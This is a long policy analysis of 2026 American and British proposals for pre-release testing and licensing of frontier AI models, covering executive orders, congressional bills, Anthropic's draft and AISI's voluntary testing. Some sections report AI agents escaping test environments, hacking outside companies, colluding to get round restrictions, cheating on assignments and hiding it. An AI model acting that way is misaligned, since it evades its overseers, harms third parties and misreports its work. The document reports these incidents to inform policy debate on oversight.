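Some of the president's allies objected even to voluntary review. The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it a few hours beforehand. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had each spoken to Trump. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

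Trump's supporters were divided. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to make testing compulsory. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the draft but conceded that a company that took part would ship later than one that didn't, and that officials who helped to choose which "trusted partners" got early access would be picking winners. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if it took 30.

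Their main reply was that if the order were cancelled, officials would still get access through private arrangements, on terms that varied from case to case. Görgen shared that worry but also disliked the draft, because it gave the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. The FDA makes its rules in public and companies can challenge its decisions in court, but the public would learn very little from a classified NSA evaluation about whether a model was safe.

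Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, without a public ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, limits government access to 30 days, down from 90. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

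Under the framework, the NSA's director would decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability in cyber operations. A developer could ask whether a model under development qualifies, and could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, and the partners would use their early access to better secure critical infrastructure.

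Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. Several news reports, including PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), instead described them as a review before public release. The order also works quite differently from Biden's, although PPC Land said it closely mirrored it. Biden's order compelled companies above a compute threshold to report information and test results. Under Trump's, the government uses a capability threshold and asks for access to the model itself, but a company can decline. Because the benchmark measures only cyber ability, a model unusually good at designing pathogens would not qualify on that ground.

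The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot cite that section as their authority for a permit system, but Congress could still create one by statute, and agencies keep the powers they have under other laws. The clause is still a fairly clear statement of the administration's policy, issued less than a month after Hassett's comparison with drug approval.

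### A House draft with a licence for auditors

The most detailed federal alternative that summer was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), usually called the Great American AI Act. The discussion draft was dated the same day as the order and carried the names of Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

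Its definitions are close to California's. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which S. 2938 does not expressly mention. A frontier developer is one that has trained such a model, or started to, and that together with its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. If that revenue was above $500 million, it is a "large" frontier developer. The revenue test would exempt a new company that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing, however capable its model.

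The act would impose transparency duties on developers, protect whistleblowers, and subject developers to audits by independent verification organisations. These private auditors would check whether a developer was complying with the act and whether its safety framework was adequate. The act would require licences for the auditors but not for AI developers.

The auditors would apply an unusual standard, under which risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in ways such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A model expected to bring very large benefits could therefore pass with a higher risk of disaster than a less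 useful one. In 2023, Gary Marcus had also proposed weighing benefits against harms, but with outside scientists checking the company's argument before release. Estimates of benefits and risks are so uncertain that an auditor could defend almost any conclusion, and the developer would have a strong interest in a finding that its mitigation is acceptable.

The draft would also give CAISI a statutory basis and have it analyse the audit reports. CAISI's listed duties are mostly research, evaluation and voluntary standards.

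In return for these federal duties, companies would gain relief from state rules and have one set to follow instead of several. The draft contains a section on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate the development of AI models, a form of preemption. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the obvious targets. The risk for supporters of stricter regulation is that states could no longer go further if the federal rules proved weak. The bill to ban superintelligence, introduced in Congress later in the year, started from the opposite premise that companies should need approval.

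### Britain's promised bill

Over the same period, the British government promised a law on testing but did not produce one. The bill that Peter Kyle planned in 2024 was meant to make the testing agreements binding. It would also have turned the institute into an arm's-length body, independent of his department, according to Tech Monitor. On 30 June 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would make testing before deployment compulsory. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

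The emphasis had changed by October, when Clark's successor, Kanishka Narayan, was asked about the effect of compulsory testing. He described AISI's work as voluntary collaboration and said it had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 again contained no AI bill, as Jones noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). In Keir Starmer's first King's Speech, 22 months earlier, the government had promised to seek "appropriate legislation".

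ControlAI, a campaign group in London, had tried to fill the gap in 2025 with a full licensing scheme. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn AISI into a regulator issuing three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who would need it | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developers planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP | A plan for reducing risks, including a way to shut down a system that poses unacceptable ones |
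| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and identity checks on customers |
| Application | Developers building applications on a licensed model | Continued compliance after modifications; automatic approval if capabilities do not rise significantly |

The training licence is a development licence, with a threshold ten times lower than that of S. 2938. The compute licence would cover much smaller facilities, starting with data centres that run at 10^17 operations per second. Such a data centre would need more than three years at full capacity to perform 10^25 operations. Biden's order had set its reporting threshold for clusters a thousand times higher. A low threshold makes it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it among small sites, but about a hundred of the specialised chips common in 2023 would be enough to reach it, so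 many university computing centres would need a licence.

The application licence would affect the most businesses. A firm adding a licensed model to its customer service software would have to apply, though approval would usually be automatic. Someone would still have to judge whether a modification had significantly improved the model.

ControlAI also proposed prohibitions that would apply below the compute thresholds. Developers would not be allowed to build systems that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks or for which they could not make a robust safety case. AI systems would not be allowed to improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, that last rule could stop a company from using one model to write the training code for another. In addition to licences, the scheme included a new AI Security Board that would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The government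 did not adopt the scheme.

### The case for leaving testing voluntary

Narayan gave the fullest defence of British policy on 8 July 2026, in evidence recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited AISI's expertise for this access and said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained it by law. He did not rule out a statute, but argued that anyone proposing one therefore had to explain why it would work better.

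Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, thought the arrangement left Britain dependent on American goodwill. He said that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and that it had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. Maynard also quoted a government report on scenarios for 2030, which warned of "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan thought that outcome unlikely but serious enough to prepare for.

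Narayan agreed with Maynard that Britain "cannot stop those models" from being released. He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, many of which anyone can download, and that the country had to become more resilient.

Narayan's evidence shows that voluntary access exists. It does not address Maynard's point about time, because a company that grants access voluntarily can also decide how long the testers get. A law could set a minimum period. However, Britain has limited leverage. Narayan said that none of the three companies was incorporated or trained its models in the country (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent). A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company might respond by launching there late or not at all.

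Britain's access to advanced models may also depend on the US government. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had delayed access to some of them in recent weeks. Under Trump's June order, American officials help choose which partners receive a covered model early.

Starmer was by then leaving office. His ministers had promised compulsory testing, but his government never brought a bill on it to Parliament. His successor, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later that month and dismissed the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as reported in Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026). Responsibility for AI moved to the Cabinet Office and a new office serving the prime minister, according to the Institute for Government. Burnham kept Narayan as AI minister and promoted him to the cabinet.

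### Agents that escaped their tests

In late July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment. Anthropic then said on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Sandle reported for Reuters.

These incidents strengthened the case for oversight, but the proposals under discussion only partly addressed them. Review before release is meant to catch a dangerous model before customers get it. These incidents happened during testing, and a rule that applies only at release would not make a company's test environment more secure. S. 2938's ban on deployment would not have covered an escape from a developer's own tests, although the developer's duty to participate in the programme might have given officials some information. The Great American AI Act defines a critical safety incident to include any loss of control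 of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Of the proposals from this period, ControlAI's came closest to addressing the problem directly, because it would prohibit systems from escaping their designated environments and require shutdown procedures before training.

In an interview published on 3 August, Narayan told Reuters that the government would look at regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) took this to mean that compulsory testing was still possible. Narayan set no date and did not say what failure would be serious enough to prompt regulation. Ministers had similarly avoided setting a measurable threshold in February 2024.

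Trump had said the previous week that his administration was "looking at controls", but that he didn't want to risk the country's lead. On 3 August an official confirmed that the White House had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published the framework in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so the public could not check what companies were asked to do or what would happen if a model tested badly.

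## September to December 2026: the permit bill in the US Congress and its rivals

The strictest American proposal of 2026 was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Two left-wing members of Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It became H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place. After that, companies would need the department's approval to release an advanced model.

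The sponsors based their case mainly on the summer's escapes. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* adds that the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating.

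Sanders and Casar also reminded the companies of their promises to stop development if they could no longer operate a system safely. Meta and OpenAI had each made this promise in 2025, and Anthropic had made a similar one in 2023. Each company decides when its own promise applies, but under the bill a government department would decide.

### The ban and its two definitions

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and a system would count as superintelligence if it met either of two definitions. The first covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

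The first definition depends on a comparison with humans, but the summary doesn't specify which humans. A model might match the average adult at most written work but fall well short of the best specialist in every field. This definition could also cover a system with no harmful tendencies. The second could cover a fairly narrow system, such as one that is superb at hacking and persuasion but poor at most other things.

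Whether the ban covers products already on sale could depend on whether it applies to systems that match human performance or only to those that exceed it. In the sponsors' summary, a system that matches human performance counts as superintelligent, but Cappelletti and Roll Call both described the banned systems as ones that exceed it. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. If that term means roughly human-level ability, Astra might be illegal under the sponsors' definition but not under the narrower one.

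The wording on easy modification matters most for open-weight models. A developer who publishes the weights of a model just below the threshold could be breaking the law if other people could easily modify the model to exceed it.

Roll Call reported that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, this ban is much broader than either definition, because a model can deceive people without being anywhere near superhuman, as OpenAI's agents arguably had that summer.

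The sponsors' summary suggests a milder approach to such abilities. The department would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, but would supervise the destruction of superintelligence. The two accounts are compatible if a company may keep a model with a banned trait while removing the trait under supervision. If the company may not keep the model, a single test that finds a banned trait could end the project.

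### A pause without a date

Development of advanced AI would stop until the new department was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the pause would last until Congress set safety rules, a much harder condition because companies would have to wait for a second Act. According to the sponsors' summary, Cappelletti and Roll Call, the department would write the rules, so MeriTalk's version is probably wrong. MeriTalk also reported that the bill was introduced on 3 September, but the sponsors had only announced it then.

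None of these accounts gives an end date for the pause, but it seems likely to last more than a year. Congress would have to fund the department, and the Senate would have to confirm a secretary. Officials would then have to draft rules, which federal agencies normally publish for comment before making them final. By comparison, the main rival bill gives an existing department 180 days to write rules on a narrower subject.

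A hostile president could prolong the pause by leaving the secretary's post empty, or end it almost at once by having the department issue minimal rules. The second is easier to imagine, because Donald Trump wants American companies to move fast.

Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But the threshold that Stan reported, 10^25 FLOP, is low by current standards, so the pause would stop a company from training a new model even on the scale of GPT-4.

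### Does the bill create a permit system?

*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) is the main source for the claim that the bill would require permits. Wilkins wrote that the bill would "functionally create a permitting process", with the department giving laboratories credentials to work on advanced AI. The sponsors' summary refers to "model review processes" for safe development and deployment, and does not use the words "permit" or "licence".

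The claim is right about release. Cappelletti and Roll Call both reported that an advanced system would need federal approval before deployment, which is in effect a deployment licence.

The evidence that companies would need permission to train is weaker. Roll Call reported that they would have to submit plans before development. That would be a development licence if a company had to wait for an answer before training, but only notification if it could start as soon as it had filed. Roll Call called the decision before release "final approval", which suggests an earlier decision, and the department's rules would cover development as well as deployment. The headline's "permission to train" is therefore plausible, but it depends on what the department could do about a plan it objected to.

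While the pause lasted, the bill would be stricter than a permit system, because no one could grant permission.

Internal deployment is another weak point. Roll Call reports that the bill ties final approval to public deployment, so a company might be able to use a finished model in its own operations while it waited. The department would probably know, though, because it would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. This monitoring is also the part of the bill most relevant to the summer's escapes.

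### What "advanced" means, and who may look inside

Wilkins reported that the secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI, using a threshold that could change with the technology. The 10^25 figure is therefore best understood as a starting point.

The threshold could reasonably move either way, depending on its purpose. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 FLOP now would need only

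10^25 / 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP,

so a secretary who wanted to keep covering the same abilities would have to cut the threshold to an eighth. Now suppose that the leading companies quadruple the size of their training runs each year. A secretary who wanted to cover only those companies would have to raise the threshold to

10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The growth rates are invented, but they show how much discretion the secretary would have. Two officials applying the same law to the same facts could set thresholds more than 500 times apart, and a mid-sized laboratory would need approval under only one of them.

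Laboratories would also have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, according to Wilkins. That goes further than S. 2938, which would require developers to hand over material on request. Inspectors could use the access to catch undeclared training, checking how many chips were running, and for how long, to see whether a run was as large as the company had said. The access would be harder to arrange where a laboratory rents its computers, because someone else owns the building.

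### Penalties and foreign policy

People who violated or tried to circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Wilkins also reported 10-year industry bans for individual employees.

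These penalties are far heavier than the fine of at least $1 million a day in S. 2938, which a rich company could pay for some time. They also cover attempts at circumvention, so they could apply to a company that split one large training run into several smaller ones to stay below the threshold. They make the vague definitions more troubling, since misjudging what counts as "a broad range" of tasks could lead to prosecution.

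The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The domestic pause would not depend on other countries doing the same. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

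The sponsors unveiled the bill during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for something more modest, an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

### One application from filing to decision

A hypothetical company, Alder, wants to train a 400-billion-parameter model using about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the published accounts, its permit application would go roughly as follows.

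| Stage | What happens | What the secretary would apparently decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The run is 3.6 times the starting threshold, so Alder has to wait for the pause to end | Where the threshold now stands, and when the rules are complete enough to end the pause |
| Filing | Alder submits its plan | What a plan must contain, and whether Alder may start training before it gets an answer |
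| Training | Officials monitor the run and visit the data centre | How often to inspect and which tests to use |
| A bad sign | The model misleads a tester in a few trials out of a thousand | Whether that is a banned precursor characteristic, and what would prove that Alder had removed it |
| Completion | Alder compares the model's abilities with people's | Which people and which tasks count |
| Decision | Alder asks for final approval | How safe is safe enough, how long the review takes and what conditions to attach |

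The last row matters most to Alder. Neither the sponsors' summary nor the press accounts mention a deadline, or a clause that approves an application if the department doesn't answer. Without either, Alder's finished model would sit unused while rivals' applications moved ahead or its technology became outdated. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft did set a 60-day deadline for officials.

An advisory board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice, but the department would make the decision. If the department refused a permit, Alder could probably go to court, since federal judges can set aside arbitrary decisions by agencies. But a loose standard makes it hard to show that a decision was arbitrary, and the model would normally stay unreleased during the case.

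### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier safety bill already before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, takes a different approach. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors.

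The bill keeps the draft's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Every developer of a model above it would have to publish a report by the time of the model's release and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Heavier duties depend on a developer's finances over the previous 36 months:

- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so, and report regularly on the risks of using its models internally.
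- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation, or IVO.

A company must meet both financial tests to face the heavier duties so, as in the earlier draft, a well-funded company with almost no sales would avoid them. The bill's supporters present the limits as a benefit. In a statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said the limits would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

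One clause sets a registration requirement that resembles a development licence. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement covers little more than the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, and the clause gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for ignoring the requirement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. Other breaches of the transparency rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

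As in the earlier draft, the licensing applies mainly to the auditors. An organisation that wants to become an IVO must send a new under secretary of commerce for AI security a plan describing its tests, methods, staff qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. The under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. Once hired, the IVO gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It must report to the under secretary and the developer at least every six months, and its work covers internal use as well as release.

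The developer chooses its own IVO, which would normally give the IVO a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires the under secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives the IVO a reason to report problems in writing. Outdated methods are also grounds for revocation. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising so far, largely because it licenses assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

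A bad report would not by itself stop a release, but according to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is fairly strong because it covers development as well as deployment. The bill defines such a risk as present or impending, and keeps the earlier draft's minimum level of harm.

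Another weakness of the bill is that officials could raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them, even if training dangerous abilities came to require less compute or money. The bill is also slow. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed, and the first report could take another six months. Even if the under secretary licensed an IVO on the day the rules were ready, the first report might arrive two years after the law passed.

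### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it reflected a policy framework it had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft requires outside evaluators to examine companies and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. A laboratory could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

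The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the company, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The harm would have to exceed the same limits as in the FRONTIER Act (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage) and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

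Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, described how the procedure heavily favours the company. The department must make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge decides every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and must consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

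The word "imminent" could also be a serious obstacle. If a model gives good advice on making a pathogen, the attack might come months later, after someone has bought equipment and learned to use it. A judge could accept that the danger was real and still find that it was not imminent. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has a similar condition, but the commerce secretary applies it first.

| Proposal | What triggers the rule | Who decides | Who bears the burden of proof | Preemption |
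| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | For approval, training above a movable threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP; for the ban, what the system can do | The new department | The company, before release | The sponsors' summary mentions none |
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue and spending for the heavier duties; for an emergency order, an imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed IVOs assess; the commerce secretary can suspend | The developer must satisfy its IVO, but the secretary must identify the risk before stopping a model | State rules on developers' risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
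| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation; for a blocking order, an imminent risk from one of three sources | A federal judge | The Commerce Department | Similar, and it also bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

If an evaluator discovered a severe danger in a model the week before its launch, the Sanders and Casar bill would keep the model off the market because no one had approved it. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend it by order. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to build and win a case, and the company could apparently launch the model on schedule in the meantime.

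Both rivals would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but not child safety laws. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. That seems right at the state level, but the draft would at least create a specific, though narrow, federal procedure for blocking a model.

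Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators later, so only Congress could fix the problem. Hashim did prefer some of the draft's provisions to those in the FRONTIER Act, including the ones on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

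Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded within days that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributed the change to safety advocates' anger. Cimino suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints, but this did not commit Anthropic to changing the court procedure.

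### Objections to the Sanders and Casar bill

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, objected to the ban on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that banning it made no sense when politicians were worried about affordability.

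Casar replied that the bill leaves most AI alone, and said he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. His answer is fair for a small model that reads scans or predicts the shape of proteins, but weaker for research that relies on the largest general-purpose models, because the pause would stop those from improving. Castro described the bill as a ban on "advances in artificial intelligence", which is too broad. How much would be lost depends largely on how long the pause lasted, which the sponsors have not said.

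The sponsors have not fully answered the complaint about breadth either. Casar described the target as systems "too powerful to control", but the first definition does not depend on whether a system can be controlled. A perfectly obedient model would be illegal if it matched people at most tasks. They could defend this as a precaution, since no one can yet prove that such a model would stay obedient. But the bill would still ban models for their ability, and a company could not avoid the ban by producing a good safety case.

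The secretary's powers should worry the bill's supporters as much as its opponents. An aggressive secretary could extend the approval requirement to hundreds of firms by lowering a single threshold, and one who opposed the law could raise it until no firm was covered. The main check in the sponsors' summary is the advisory board, which can only advise. Congress could limit the secretary's discretion and keep the approval requirement by writing a minimum and maximum threshold into the bill, along with a deadline for decisions.

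Some people who share the sponsors' fears had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Casar argued against relying on the companies, saying that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

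### Prospects

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The tracking service LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bills before Congress will almost certainly lapse on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

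They will do so in a friendlier Congress, because the Democrats won the midterm elections in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day one", and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is promoting the bill with Sanders and Casar. Wilkins thought the bill was gaining support but that moderate Democrats might not back it. A bill that splits the party is unlikely to get 60 votes in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act already has Republican sponsors, and a Democratic majority could make it stricter, for instance by letting officials lower the thresholds.

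The administration has opposed new AI regulators throughout the autumn. At the start of September it co-hosted a meeting where all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating regulatory bodies specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Three weeks later Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win outright.

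Trump's tone softened a little after the elections. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Unless he changes his mind, passing a law that requires federal approval for AI models before his term ends in January 2029 would take enough votes to override his veto, including those of many Republicans.

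## October and November 2026: Britain's voluntary testing and new powers over essential services

In autumn 2026, British ministers were trying to keep their voluntary testing arrangement going and had no permit bill to debate. In October they added a clause on AI to a cyber security bill already in the House of Lords. The clause could eventually affect American developers, mainly through the power companies, data centres and similar businesses that use their models.

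### How AISI gets hold of a model

AISI has to ask a company for access to its model. If the company agrees, the institute's staff test before launch whether the model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and how much work it takes to get past its safeguards. They also look for signs that it might escape its operators' control. The company decides which version they see and for how long, which is why Charlie Maynard could complain in July that AISI had only interim results for two of Anthropic's models.

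The testers tell the developer what they found, ideally while it still has time to strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch. They can also warn ministers and help the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, to prepare. But they can't order the company to do anything, so a developer could learn that its safeguards had failed and still launch the next day. AISI could embarrass the company by publishing the result, but it has some reason to be cautious about doing so because it will want to test that company's next model too.

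In 2026 AISI also needed Washington's cooperation. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting the latest models. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the government had responded by working with the companies and the US government over the previous few weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Ministers had done this at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and then in discussions at the United Nations in New York. AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

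"Retain" probably understates how close Britain came to losing its access, since Muncaster said the testing had resumed. The episode also weakens Narayan's argument in July that AISI's expertise had won Britain access that no other country outside the United States had, because AISI had the same expertise during the block. A British law requiring companies to hand over models might not have helped either, because an American company would have faced conflicting demands from two governments and would probably have obeyed its own.

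Narayan also told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks of their own systems. AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists, gives ministers a second opinion, but it can test a system only if the company agrees. If the results are bad, ministers can only ask the company to act on them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan's message to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

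In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The new inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. That is a fair point, but the 1833 inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's consent, and AISI's staff have no such power over a laboratory.

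### The other measures of 12 October

Most of the statement was about defending the country against AI that others had built. Two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of this work. This is probably the statement's most concrete measure, and it needs no new law because the government is fixing its own software.

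Plans for dealing with runaway agents were at a much earlier stage. The NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport were working out how the government should respond when an agent causes serious harm, which Narayan called taking "the first steps". The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. Officials would have to find out what had gone wrong, contain it and help the people affected.

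The government would also explore verification, or ways for outsiders to check a company's claims about how it builds and runs its systems. Narayan hoped to draw on British experience in hardware design. A chip that kept a trustworthy record of its work, for instance, could show whether a training run was as large as the developer had declared. Such a record would make a compute threshold easier to enforce, though Narayan did not propose one.

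An AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance and reporting directly to the prime minister, would lead the wider work. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Narayan wanted AISI to help shape international technical standards. He said it is impossible to be "an isolated island" when anyone can download capable models.

### A cyber security bill acquires an AI clause

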